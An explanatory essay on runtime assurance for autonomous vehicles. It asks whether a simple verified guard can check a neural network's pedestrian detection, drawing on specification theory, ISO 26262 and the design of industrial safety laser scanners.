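# Whether a simple safety guard can check what a learned perception system reports

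## Guards, specifications and integrity levels

In runtime assurance, a small, thoroughly verified component, called a guard, watches a large component that nobody can verify and forces a safe action, usually a stop, when it detects a breach of a stated condition. Engineers use this technique for cars and robots because these machines now rely on learned perception, in which a trained model, usually a neural network, turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings. Such a model does well on average but sometimes fails in ways its makers did not foresee. Engineers disagree about whether a guard can catch these errors. Much of the disagreement arises because they can verify a guard only against a written rule, and nobody has written a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian.

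A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when its perception network fails to report a pedestrian standing in the lane, so the planning software holds the car's speed. This error is a miss, a failure to report something that is there. If a small guard has to recognise pedestrians itself to catch the miss, it needs much of what made the network complex and is no longer small.

Researchers have taken four positions on whether a simple guard can check learned perception. Some hold that no simple guard can work because the definition of "pedestrian" is missing. Others would instead have the guard check whether any solid object occupies the space ahead. A third group defines perception as correct unless an error could make the car unsafe. A fourth would have the learned system supply evidence for its claims, which a small checker then verifies.

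### The guard arrangement

The arrangement has several names. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered it for control systems as the Simplex architecture. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed it for self-driving cars as a monitor/actuator pair, and safety engineers also call the two parts a doer and a checker. Aerospace engineers have used it in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

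*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a clear illustration using two sorting programs, a fast one too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that is formally verified. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a short verified routine goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. If the list fails this check, or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a human did the sorting in its place.

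A simple guard works well for sorting because checking an answer takes far less work than finding one, and everything needed for the check is in the computer's memory. Perception is harder to guard because confirming that a street has no pedestrian takes about as much work as looking for one, and whether one is there depends on the world outside the computer.

Control problems fall somewhere between. Often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the correct one, so Sha's guard rejects only commands that might make the vehicle unstable and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its normal flight controller is complex and finely optimised, while its secondary controller uses control laws derived from those of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one can keep it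 stable.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synergistic Simplex* that a guard keeps the system safe under three assumptions. First, the check is sound, meaning that any action that passes it is safe in the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. Second, the vehicle starts in a state where the guard has a safe action available, and this action always leads to another such state. Third, the guard's software works within its stated limits. The system executes the complex part's proposal, a revised proposal, or the guard's own fallback. Either proposal must have passed the check, and the fallback is safe by assumption, so every executed action is safe.

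The proof assumes that x is known. On a street, x includes whether someone is standing in the lane, but a guard for perception has to determine this from sensor data. The guard's validity assumptions, the conditions under which its guarantee holds, therefore include everything this requires of the world and the sensor, such as a clean lens and a surface that reflects enough light.

### A test for whether the guard suffices

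The arrangement is attractive because, if the guard contains every dangerous error of the complex part, only the guard needs the strictest verification. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) offers a thought experiment to test whether the guard does this, in which the complex part is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to do as much harm as it can. If it could still compromise safety, it is safety-relevant, and its developers must build it to a correspondingly high standard.

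A designer can treat the network as malicious, even though nobody expects it to deceive the guard on purpose, because assuming the worst means not having to guess which errors are likely.

The car's guard fails this test if it only checks that the planned path avoids every object on the network's list. A malicious network could leave a person off the list. The path would then pass the check, and the car would hit the person. Verifying the guard's code, however carefully, doesn't prevent this, because the guard relies on the network it is supposed to check. To pass the test, the guard must be able to sense the street and decide whether the path is safe without relying on the network.

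Kane and colleagues describe subtler failures of the same type. A guard may monitor a heartbeat, a regular signal meant to show that the complex software is running, while a hardware timer goes on producing the signal after the software has crashed. Designers may also let the complex part overrule the guard when the complex part is confident, usually because the guard is too cautious. A simple guard approximates, so it may keep a wide margin around every obstacle and bar the car from an alley that the car would fit through. It will also cause false stops, halting the car when nothing dangerous is there. Making the guard less cautious makes it more complex, but letting the complex part overrule it defeats its purpose.

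According to Bansal and colleagues, safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using information from an unverifiable learned component. They prove conditions under which a guard may still use some of this information, such as the position of lane markings.

### Complete and partial specifications

A specification is a rule that relates inputs to outputs. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write it as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input I that satisfies the precondition, I and its output F(I) together must satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. For example, sorting numbers has a complete specification because a list of numbers has only one sorted order. A partial specification must allow at least one output for each legal input but may allow several.

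Salay and Czarnecki can specify pedestrians only partially. They give a necessary condition, a height of less than eight feet, and a sufficient condition, a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. Both hold with high likelihood rather than certainty. A guard can use the height rule to catch a network that reports a twelve-foot pedestrian, but not one that misses a pedestrian, because a report of "no pedestrian" breaks no rule about what pedestrians must be like. To catch a miss, the guard needs a sufficient condition. If something ahead meets that condition and the network reports nobody, the network is wrong. But the sufficient condition is harder for a simple program to check, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is.

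A partial specification can also relate one output to another. An invariant is a change g to the input image I that should not change the output of the network F, so F(g(I)) should equal F(I). For example, g might shift the image one pixel to the right. A guard could run the network on both images and signal a fault if the outputs differ. It would miss the error if the network failed to detect the person in both images.

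### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

"Do not hit people" looks like a specification, but no program could implement it as it stands, because it mentions things that the program never receives. The software theorists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the distinction in the 1990s. In the version that Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives, a requirement R is a condition on the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. A specification S is a condition on only those events and states that the world and the machine share, such as a sensor reading or a motor command. Assertions E describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine. The engineer's task is to show that

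E, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement follows from the assertions and the specification together, without any further knowledge of the world.

Jackson gives the example of a lift. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the car coasted 14 inches instead, the software would still meet its specification, but passengers would face a step of almost six inches. Jackson observes that such failures, in which the software is correct but a belief about the world is false, can be disastrous.

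For the car in the street, R is that it does not hit people. S might be that the guard commands full braking whenever the lidar registers a solid object in the lane within 20 metres. E would then have to cover the reflectivity of clothing, the state of the sensor and the grip of the tyres. With illustrative figures, a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, plus 3 more if the guard takes a fifth of a second to react, so it stops within the 20 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 32 metres before counting the reaction time, so it hits the person even though the guard meets S. Mathematical proof can settle whether the guard meets S, but deciding whether E is true takes measurement and judgement. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) recommends considering each assumption in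 turn and deciding whether the system should detect its failure, based on how likely the failure is and how serious the consequences would be.

Jackson also warns that the basic terms of a description should name only things that people or machines can recognise reliably, so a convenient noun may not qualify. Airlines routinely use the word "flight", but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as one. A keypress is unambiguous because engineers designed the keyboard to make it so. By this test, "a laser return at 14 metres" is a good basic term and "pedestrian" is a doubtful one.

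A requirement may also depend on information the machine cannot get. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the equipment cannot tell one passenger from another. The same limit applies to guards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant state to it at run time.

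### Checking offline and checking at run time

Before a car goes on sale, its developers can check the network against human labels. People mark every pedestrian in recorded scenes, and a program counts the network's misses and false detections. The labels stand in for the specification that nobody has written, so offline checking can test claims about what kind of thing is present (class claims).

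On the road, a guard has no labels to check against, only its sensors and whatever rule its designers gave it. An offline test may establish how often the network misses a pedestrian, but not whether it is missing one now. Labels are also finite in number, whereas even a partial specification covers every possible input. For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki recommend using partial specifications both after training, to verify the model, and in operation, where a violation signals a fault and triggers an intervention.

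*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of safety engineers and researchers from industry and universities. The participants judged that engineers currently rely only on test evidence to argue that learned components are safe, and that rule-based monitors will probably be impossible for some of these components.

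### The weaker claim and the stronger requirement

Much of the argument about guards depends on the fact that "this space is occupied" is a weaker, less informative claim than "there is a pedestrian here", which is easy to get backwards. An occupancy claim means that some solid thing, of whatever kind, is in a region of space. Every pedestrian is a solid thing, so the pedestrian claim implies the occupancy claim, but the reverse does not hold.

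It is tempting to conclude that detecting occupancy asks less of a system than detecting pedestrians. In one respect it asks more. Compare the two requirements:

- If a pedestrian is in the region, report it.
- If anything solid is in the region, report it.

Here the claim is in the "if" part, where a weaker condition applies to more cases. A system that reports everything solid must report the location of every pedestrian, as well as the crates, bollards and parked vans that a system reporting pedestrians may ignore. Salay and Czarnecki therefore call "detect obstacles within 10 meters" the stronger requirement, and they think engineers could specify it precisely and program it with conventional sensors and signal processing. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is a weaker requirement, but nobody can write it down completely.

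"A pedestrian is there" is a stronger claim than "something is there", but "no pedestrian is there" is a weaker claim than "nothing is there". An occupancy guard therefore affects the network's negative reports differently from its positive ones.

| In the lane | "No pedestrian" is | A correct occupancy guard finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | False, a miss | Occupied | The car stops and the guard has caught the miss |
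| A fallen crate | True | Occupied | The car stops, though the report was accurate |
| Nothing | True | Empty | The car drives on |

The guard checks only whether the lane is occupied, not whether the network has classified an obstacle correctly. If the guard finds the lane empty, it follows that there is no pedestrian in it. If it finds the lane occupied, the car stops whether or not the network is right. This is enough to avoid a collision, but not to choose which of two obstacles to hit, which is Salay and Czarnecki's example of a decision that requires knowing the obstacle's class.

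### Integrity levels and decomposition

Safety standards use integrity levels to grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. ISO 13849, for machinery, has performance levels (PL) a to e. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, of which D is the strictest, and a "quality management" (QM) category where ordinary good practice is enough. In ISO 26262, a level is first assigned to a hazard. The safety goal that addresses the hazard inherits that level, as does every requirement that developers derive from the goal. A higher level requires more rigorous design, testing and documentation, but what a rating covers is disputed.

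Decomposition makes guards economical because it lets developers divide a strict requirement between two independent components, so that a strictly rated guard allows the other component a lower rating. Sha gives an aviation precedent in which a flight guidance system certified only to Level C of the avionics software standard steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest. Independence is a demanding condition, because faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the guard, and a single cause must not defeat both, as a mud-covered lidar would if the guard and the network both depended on it. Troubitsyna and colleagues caution against claiming diversity between components without proof that they are sufficiently dissimilar. ISO 26262 also assumes that developers have completely specified the safety requirements of each component. They can plausibly do this for a guard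 that detects obstacles, but they have not managed it for one that detects pedestrians.

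## The position that "pedestrian" cannot be specified

Some engineers doubt that anyone will ever write a complete specification of "pedestrian", and conclude that no simple guard can check what a network reports about pedestrians. They argue that engineers train a network to find pedestrians because they cannot write a rule that finds them. On their view, a guard needs the same rule, because it must decide from sensor data whether a pedestrian is present. Without that rule, engineers can only build a guard that is a learned detector, roughly as complex and as hard to verify as the network, or a guard that checks something other than whether a pedestrian is present.

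Salay and Czarnecki, who credit the point about perception to earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, propose adding a requirement based on this reasoning to ISO 26262. Developers would have to assess whether a conventional program could meet a safety requirement and, if it could, write that program. In a company that followed this rule, no safety-related learned component would have a complete specification, because developers would have programmed any component that had one.

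*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French working group on aviation, rail and cars, observes that developers also choose machine learning for its performance, generally using it where no other technique works as well. A programmed pedestrian detector might therefore be possible but perform worse. A guard can perform worse than the component it watches, as the Boeing 777's secondary controller does. But engineers could verify that controller because stability has a mathematical definition. To verify even a poor pedestrian detector, they would need a written specification of which images contain pedestrians.

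A guard could avoid this problem by comparing the network's answer with that of a second learned detector. If each detector missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in a million cases. But independence is hard to show. Delseny and colleagues list ways to make two detectors differ, including their training data, type of model, sensors and hardware, but they regard estimating how far these differences prevent shared failures as an open challenge. Both detectors could miss a person in an unusual costume if neither was trained on many costumes. Engineers would also have two components that they could not verify against a specification, instead of one.

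### Attempts at a definition

Delseny and colleagues begin with the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This definition leaves out someone in a wheelchair, whom the car must also avoid hitting. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" in the specification includes wheelchair users, but "person" then needs a definition, and the dictionary offers "human". Each repair replaces a term with a supposedly more basic one, and the process never reaches a term that needs no further explanation.

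The white paper concedes that defining a pedestrian as someone "going on foot" may have been an invalid specification, since it picked out the wrong people. "Person" is closer to what the engineers meant, but it gives a program no way to recognize one. It also covers people whom nobody would call pedestrians, such as the driver of the next car.

Salay and Czarnecki describe a pedestrian's body instead of using a dictionary definition. Their sufficient condition, a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, fits most people on a pavement. It leaves out a person sitting in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is hidden behind another object. The last case differs from the others because the person has a head that the image doesn't show. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the image may show only an arm and half a torso, and the condition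 would then fail when the car needs to brake.

An engineer could add clauses for seated figures, missing limbs and partly hidden bodies, but each clause also covers more things that are not people. A torso with no visible head or legs might be a coat on a stand. The original condition has this problem too, since a shop mannequin has every part on the list. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using context to exclude such cases, for example by ruling out figures in shop windows or requiring a pedestrian to be within some distance of the road. But a mannequin on the pavement outside a shop would pass both tests.

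Their necessary condition, a height of under 8 feet (about 2.4 metres), rules out lorries and lamp-posts, but dogs, bollards and dustbins all satisfy it. A tall parent carrying a child on their shoulders comes close to exceeding even this limit. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can only partly capture human categories of this kind, and that people also need examples.

### The grounding problem

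Writing the description in formal logic makes it more precise without making it easier to check. Salay and Czarnecki express their sufficient condition for an image I as:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, I is an object that contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, suitably connected. The formula drops the standing posture that the English version includes. A computer could evaluate it instantly if something told it which parts of the image were legs, torsos, arms and heads. But a camera supplies only an array of numbers for brightness and colour, and nobody has a complete definition of "leg" in those terms either. The formula therefore defines "pedestrian" using four concepts that have the same problem. Salay and Czarnecki call this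 a grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science.

A correct proof about a guard can therefore be worth very little. Engineers could prove that the guard's code evaluates the formula exactly as written, but the code would still depend on a trained network to identify legs. If the network missed the legs of the person in the lane, the verified code would correctly evaluate the condition as false.

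Delseny and colleagues call this difficulty a semantic gap between the concept in the specification, such as "human", and the data the system receives, such as an image. They note that machine learning excels where this gap is large. The engineers who most want a guard for a learned component are therefore likely to be working on problems where a written rule is hardest to connect to the data.

The height rule is easier to tie to sensor data because height can be measured. Lidar returns points in three dimensions, so once a program has separated an object from its surroundings, it can calculate the object's height from its highest and lowest points. A single camera image does not give height directly, because a 1.2-metre child at 10 metres fills as many rows of pixels as a 2.4-metre object at 20 metres.

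Salay and Czarnecki propose narrowing the gap with a specification language closer to images. One candidate is a wire-frame, which represents the body as jointed rods. Another is a deformable part model, which detects a figure by its parts and allows their positions to vary. Developers still train such a model partly from examples, but they accept it as a specification because a person can inspect it and understand its limits. Salay and Czarnecki also ask that a specification cover a large set of cases, have a formally defined meaning, and allow a program to draw inferences from it.

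In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) also consider wire-frames intuitive and practical, and point out that part models have worked for pedestrian detection. A guard built this way could be easier to inspect than a modern network. But its model of a person would still come partly from examples, so engineers would have to rely on test results to show that it finds people, as they do for the network.

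### Whether vagueness is special to machine learning

Engineers met vague requirements long before they used neural networks. Delseny and colleagues say that any definition outside mathematics has this kind of ambiguity, and Jackson's example of the cancelled flight comes from ordinary business software. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, makes a similar point about the gap between the specification designers have in mind and the one a system's behaviour reveals. He writes that the gap is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software, and that machine learning just provides new ways to produce it.

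The argument that "pedestrian" cannot be specified is weaker if the only problem is that the word is vague. A regulator could settle the borderline cases by listing wheelchair users, skateboarders and people climbing out of cars, and the misses that worry engineers mostly involve people whom everyone would call pedestrians anyway. But even a definition that everyone accepted would not help a guard find pedestrians in an image, so the grounding problem would remain.

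In ordinary engineering, a written specification links the vague requirement to what the machine can sense. The engineer who chose the sensor in Jackson's lift judged how it relates to the floor, and others can inspect and test that judgement. With a pedestrian detector, the network's training produces the link between pixels and people, and nobody writes it down. Machine learning has therefore removed the intermediate specification against which engineers would normally verify a guard, although it has not made the requirement vaguer.

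### Examples in place of a rule

Labelled images can partly specify what counts as a pedestrian. Delseny and colleagues argue that developers should treat the training data as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. In some cases, they say, data may be the only way to specify the intended function.

Salay and Czarnecki consider a training set an inadequate substitute for a specification because it is finite and may not represent the road. Training does not verify the network either, because it fits the network to the same examples that would be used to check it. They still want developers to write requirements for the data, including better coverage of the situations where an error would do the most harm.

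Labels also depend on the people who write them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time. A structured labelling tool improved consistency. People probably agree with themselves more often about pedestrians than about web pages, so the experiment shows that labels can be inconsistent but doesn't measure how inconsistent they are for street scenes.

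In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) proposes extracting a universally accepted benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in a dataset and in the model trained on it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a later framework by Barzamini and Rahimi that collects a field's concepts and their variations, then compares them with those in the data. This comparison might reveal that a dataset contains no wheelchair users. But because it is done offline, it would not help a guard decide whether the shape ahead is someone in a wheelchair.

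A guard can also check whether the current input resembles the training data. Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that measure how far inputs and outputs on the road have drifted from those in training, and others that raise an alarm when the network's neurons fire in an unfamiliar pattern. In 2021 they considered these methods unfinished research with no guarantee of reliability. Familiarity is only loosely related to correctness, because the network may handle a strange scene well and miss a pedestrian in an ordinary one.

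### What the missing specification cost in 2018

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much of ISO 26262 a developer could still use without a specification. The software part of the 2011 edition lists 83 methods, and they considered those for verification and testing. Verification here means examining the design and code, for example by inspection or formal proof, while testing means running the software.

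For each integrity level a, they gave a method m a weight R(m, a) of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. They set C(m) to 1 if developers could still apply the method under a given condition, and to 0 if not. The score is:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

For example, if the standard highly recommended one method and recommended two others, and only the highly recommended one remained usable, the score would be 2/4, or 50%. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over ASIL A to D, and the results hardly varied from level to level.

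| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but the model is opaque | 26% | 97% |

Testing depends heavily on a specification because a tester needs to know the right answer, while verification depends more on being able to read the model. Salay and Czarnecki remark that a person reading through an interpretable pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without a specification, because all humans are experts at recognising pedestrians.

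A neural network for pedestrian detection normally has neither a complete specification nor a readable structure. The table does not cover the case where both are missing, but that case cannot leave more methods usable than when only one is missing. Based on the lower figure in each column, at most 26% of the weighted verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain usable.

These figures describe how well ISO 26262, a standard written for conventional software, fitted learned components in 2018, not how often such components fail. They rest on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of each method. The standard also treats every failed software test as serious, whereas a trained network normally gets some of its test cases wrong. In response, Salay and Czarnecki rewrote the standard's demand for complete requirements so that developers would instead write the strongest partial specification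 they could, along with a specification of the data.

### What standards and developers ask for now

ISO 21448 was still a draft when Salay and Czarnecki made their count. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those caused by a camera algorithm that performs poorly in low sun. The draft covered limitations of learned algorithms in its hazard analysis and vehicle tests but set no requirements for developing the software itself.

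ISO published the finished standard in 2022. Developers who follow it describe the intended function, look for weaknesses in its specification or performance, identify the conditions that trigger them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They therefore treat an incomplete specification as a possible source of hazards to investigate and reduce. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned system from those of the vehicle, set requirements for its data, and assemble an argument that their evidence is sufficient. Neither document contains a rule for recognising pedestrians that a guard could use.

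The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins describes how researchers recommend deriving such requirements, focusing on two processes from the University of York. SACE covers the whole autonomous system. Developers start with the conditions in which the system will operate, then identify hazardous scenarios, define a safe way of operating and divide the resulting requirements among the components. For a learned component, they then use AMLAS to turn its share into requirements on the model and the data. The data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

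*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also suggests taking criteria for acceptable risk from the performance of an existing system, from established standards, or from experts and users who understand where the system will work. A developer can use these sources to decide how often a detector may miss a pedestrian, but they do not define what a pedestrian is. Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to formulate requirements for a learned component or judge whether those requirements are adequate.

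*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) compares several formats, from plain language and user stories to formal methods and data used as requirements, and proposes a tabular one. It points out that, with any of these formats, developers struggle to write testable requirements because they seldom know a learned component's results in advance.

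Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, studied a camera system that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway. They started from the hazard of leaving the lane and derived numerical requirements for the network that detects lane markings. They also divided the operating conditions into smaller domains, such as sun and rain, so that each requirement applies to stated conditions.

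Their 30-centimetre minimum length partly specifies what counts as a lane marking, excluding debris and fragments of worn paint. They took the figure from the shortest standard broken marking and expect to adjust it after testing. This approach suits lane markings because they are painted to a standard, but no such standard exists for pedestrians.

### Partial rules at run time

The main reply to the argument is that engineers who cannot write the whole rule can still write parts of it, and a guard can enforce those parts on the road. Giunchiglia and Stoian (2023) note that learned models can violate known requirements based on background knowledge, so even modest rules can catch errors. Salay and Czarnecki suggest several kinds of partial rule, which differ in what they could detect.

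| Rule | What a guard could catch | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is under 8 feet tall | A lorry reported as a pedestrian | Every missed pedestrian, and a bollard reported as a pedestrian |
| Shifting the image does not change the answer | A person detected in only one of two shifted copies | A person missed in both copies |
| Adding snow does not change the answer | A detection that depends on clear weather | A person missed with and without snow |
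| The heights of reported pedestrians fit a known distribution | A long run of reports with too few children | Any single error |
| A pedestrian is not in a shop window | A mannequin reported from a window | A mannequin on the pavement, and every missed pedestrian |

Rules that a simple program can check, such as the height limit, mostly catch objects wrongly reported as pedestrians. These errors can cause needless braking, but failing to detect a real pedestrian can kill someone. The distribution of reported heights could reveal a tendency to miss children, but only after many reports, so it could not protect a child who is in the road now.

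Checks based on invariance can catch some misses, but they have limits. Salay and Czarnecki recommend choosing a type of model that already has the desired property, such as a convolutional network, which is largely insensitive to shifts by design. The better that design works, the less a run-time test for shifts can reveal. Adding snow is a more demanding test, but realistic snow is hard to produce with a short program, and researchers have used generative adversarial networks, a type of learned image generator. A guard that contained one would add a second learned component that nobody can fully specify.

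Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that complete specification is impractical, that partial specification is viable, and that run-time monitoring will be essential to bridge the gaps it leaves. They acknowledge that it is hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient. A monitor cannot close the gaps in a partial specification if it has only that specification to work from. Salay and Czarnecki state this limit explicitly for plausibility checks and external monitors, which can check only what the specification covers. To catch the remaining errors, a guard would need another source of information or a different claim to check.

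Salay and Czarnecki also suggest a fallback, adapted from the Simplex architecture. When the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the system applies the height rule, which treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. The planner then allows for unpredictable movement. This helps when confidence is low, but not when the network misses a person entirely or confidently labels them as a post. The fallback would also fail the test of imagining the complex part as malicious, because it depends on the network's own confidence.

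Engineers could drop the confidence condition and treat every object under 8 feet as a possible pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki consider this unrealistic as a rule for all objects, and a planner that followed it would have to allow for any dustbin moving into the road. But a car that only has to avoid hitting things does not need to predict what a dustbin will do, so Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to detect obstacles is enough.

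## The position that the guard should check occupancy, as factory safety sensors do

Engineers who cannot program a guard to recognise pedestrians may still be able to program it to detect solid objects. This substitution follows from the decision rule that Salay and Czarnecki propose for ISO 26262, which reserves machine learning for requirements that developers cannot acceptably program. If the system would still work acceptably, developers can replace "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with the stronger requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program that. The exception is a car that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

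If a component has to meet both requirements, Salay and Czarnecki suggest dividing it, so that a program detects obstacles and a learned model detects pedestrians. They make a similar distinction within a single network that puts a box around each object and labels it. If safety depends only on the box, developers need not apply the same rigour to the label. This protects people less than dividing the component, because a network trained on a fixed list of categories may draw no box around something that isn't on the list.

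Whether the system still works acceptably depends largely on how often it stops for harmless things. Factories can usually tolerate these stops, because a robot arm can halt whenever anything enters the area around it and still do its job, provided that workers keep the area clear. Manufacturers have built safety sensors on this principle for decades. The first edition of the international standard for safety laser scanners came out in 2001, according to CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2008), a European version of that standard.

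### How a safety laser scanner works

A safety laser scanner is a small box that engineers fix to a machine or to the front of a driverless factory vehicle. According to SICK's *microScan3* (2016), the manual for one model, a rotating mirror sweeps short pulses of infrared light across a flat fan of up to 275 degrees. When a pulse hits an object, some of the light comes back, and the scanner calculates the distance from the delay, which is about 37 billionths of a second for an object 5.5 metres away.

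An engineer draws a protective field within this fan, reaching up to 4 or 5.5 metres depending on the model. When the scanner detects an object inside the field, it switches off a pair of safety outputs, and the machine's control system must then stop the dangerous movement. The scanner compares measured distances with a stored boundary, whatever the object is, so the check is simple enough for engineers to specify and verify.

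The mirror takes 40 milliseconds to turn at the standard setting, and by default the scanner needs two turns to respond. With 10 milliseconds for processing, the response time is 90 milliseconds. Engineers can raise the number of turns to 16 so that stray light from another scanner is less likely to stop the machine. But this raises the response time to 650 milliseconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 0.9 metres in the extra time. Where a scanner guards a doorway, SICK instructs installers to keep to two turns, because a person could otherwise pass through the scan plane undetected.

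### What the standard requires

The current rules for these devices are in the fourth edition of IEC 61496-3, *Safety of machinery*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in August 2025. The standard covers devices meant to detect people or parts of people, but its detection requirement is that the scanner must respond whenever a test piece is anywhere in the detection zone, whether the piece is still or moving.

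For a scanner with a flat detection zone, the test piece is a very dark cylinder. Its diameter must be between 30 and 200 millimetres, and the supplier states it as the size of the smallest object the scanner can reliably detect. *Safety Scanner calibration*, by Acktar, which makes black coatings for these targets, gives a reflectance of 1.6 to 2.0% at the scanner's wavelength and a length of at least 200 millimetres. SICK states a minimum reflectance of 1.8% for its scanner, and Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* gives the same figure for a competing one.

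The standard's scope excludes "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", so a scanner that cannot tell a worker from a chair can still fully comply with the standard.

The IEC standard is more precise than Salay and Czarnecki's requirement because it states a measurable size and reflectance. The word "obstacle" in their requirement is also vague, since it is unclear whether a sheet of paper, a puddle or a cloud of dust counts as one.

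The result is still a partial specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense. It requires the scanner to trigger when a test piece is present, but a smaller or darker object may or may not trigger it. A scanner that always kept the machine switched off would also satisfy this requirement. This one-sided rule is enough for catching misses, because "an object at least as large and as reflective as the test piece is in the zone" is a sufficient condition that a program can check.

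The requirement also has to allow for noise in the measurements. IEC defines the detection zone as the area in which the scanner detects the test piece with a minimum required probability. If a scanner's distance readings are equally likely to be too long or too short, a test piece exactly on the edge of the zone would read as outside it half the time.

The supplier therefore adds a tolerance zone beyond the edge, where an object also triggers the scanner. If this zone is 50 millimetres wide, or five standard deviations, and the errors follow a normal distribution, a single reading of that test piece falls beyond the zone about once in 3.5 million measurements. When the scanner needs several detections in a row, each one must be more reliable. If it must detect the test piece on 16 successive turns and each detection independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 16 succeed only 85% of the time.

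### How a black cylinder stands for a leg

A scanner with a horizontal fan of beams detects a standing person by their legs. SICK specifies a resolution of 70 millimetres or finer for this, meaning that the scanner must detect a cylinder 70 millimetres across. An ankle is narrower than that, so a fan at ankle height may miss it. At 300 millimetres or more above the floor, the fan crosses the calf, which is wide enough. A scanner mounted lower needs a finer resolution.

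Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a guide from another sensor manufacturer, gives the rule as a formula, with the height H of the fan above the floor and the cylinder diameter d both in millimetres:

d ≤ H/15 + 50

This allows a 50-millimetre cylinder at floor level, a 70-millimetre one at a height of 300 millimetres, and one of about 117 millimetres at 1 metre. CENELEC gives the same range, 50 to 117 millimetres, for devices that detect a person walking along the plane of the fan.

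The formula is a simple written model of the human body, in which the narrowest part that the scanner must find gets wider with height above the floor. People worked out the model once, before anyone installed the scanner, and others can check it with a tape measure. Nobody can check a pedestrian detector's learned link between pixels and people this way. The model is crude and doesn't cover somebody crawling under a high scanning beam or stepping over a low one, so installers have to block those routes by other means, such as a fence.

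The cylinder is a worst case because a wider object is hit by at least as many beams. In one design that IEC describes, the centres of neighbouring beams are at most half the cylinder's diameter apart, which is 35 millimetres for a 70-millimetre cylinder. SICK's beam is 20 millimetres wide at 5.5 metres, so at least one beam lands entirely on the cylinder wherever it stands.

The same geometry limits the range. Beams 35 millimetres apart at 5.5 metres are separated by a little over a third of a degree, so at 2.3 metres the gap is about 15 millimetres, half the diameter of a 30-millimetre cylinder. SICK limits the protective field to 2.3 metres at the 30-millimetre setting.

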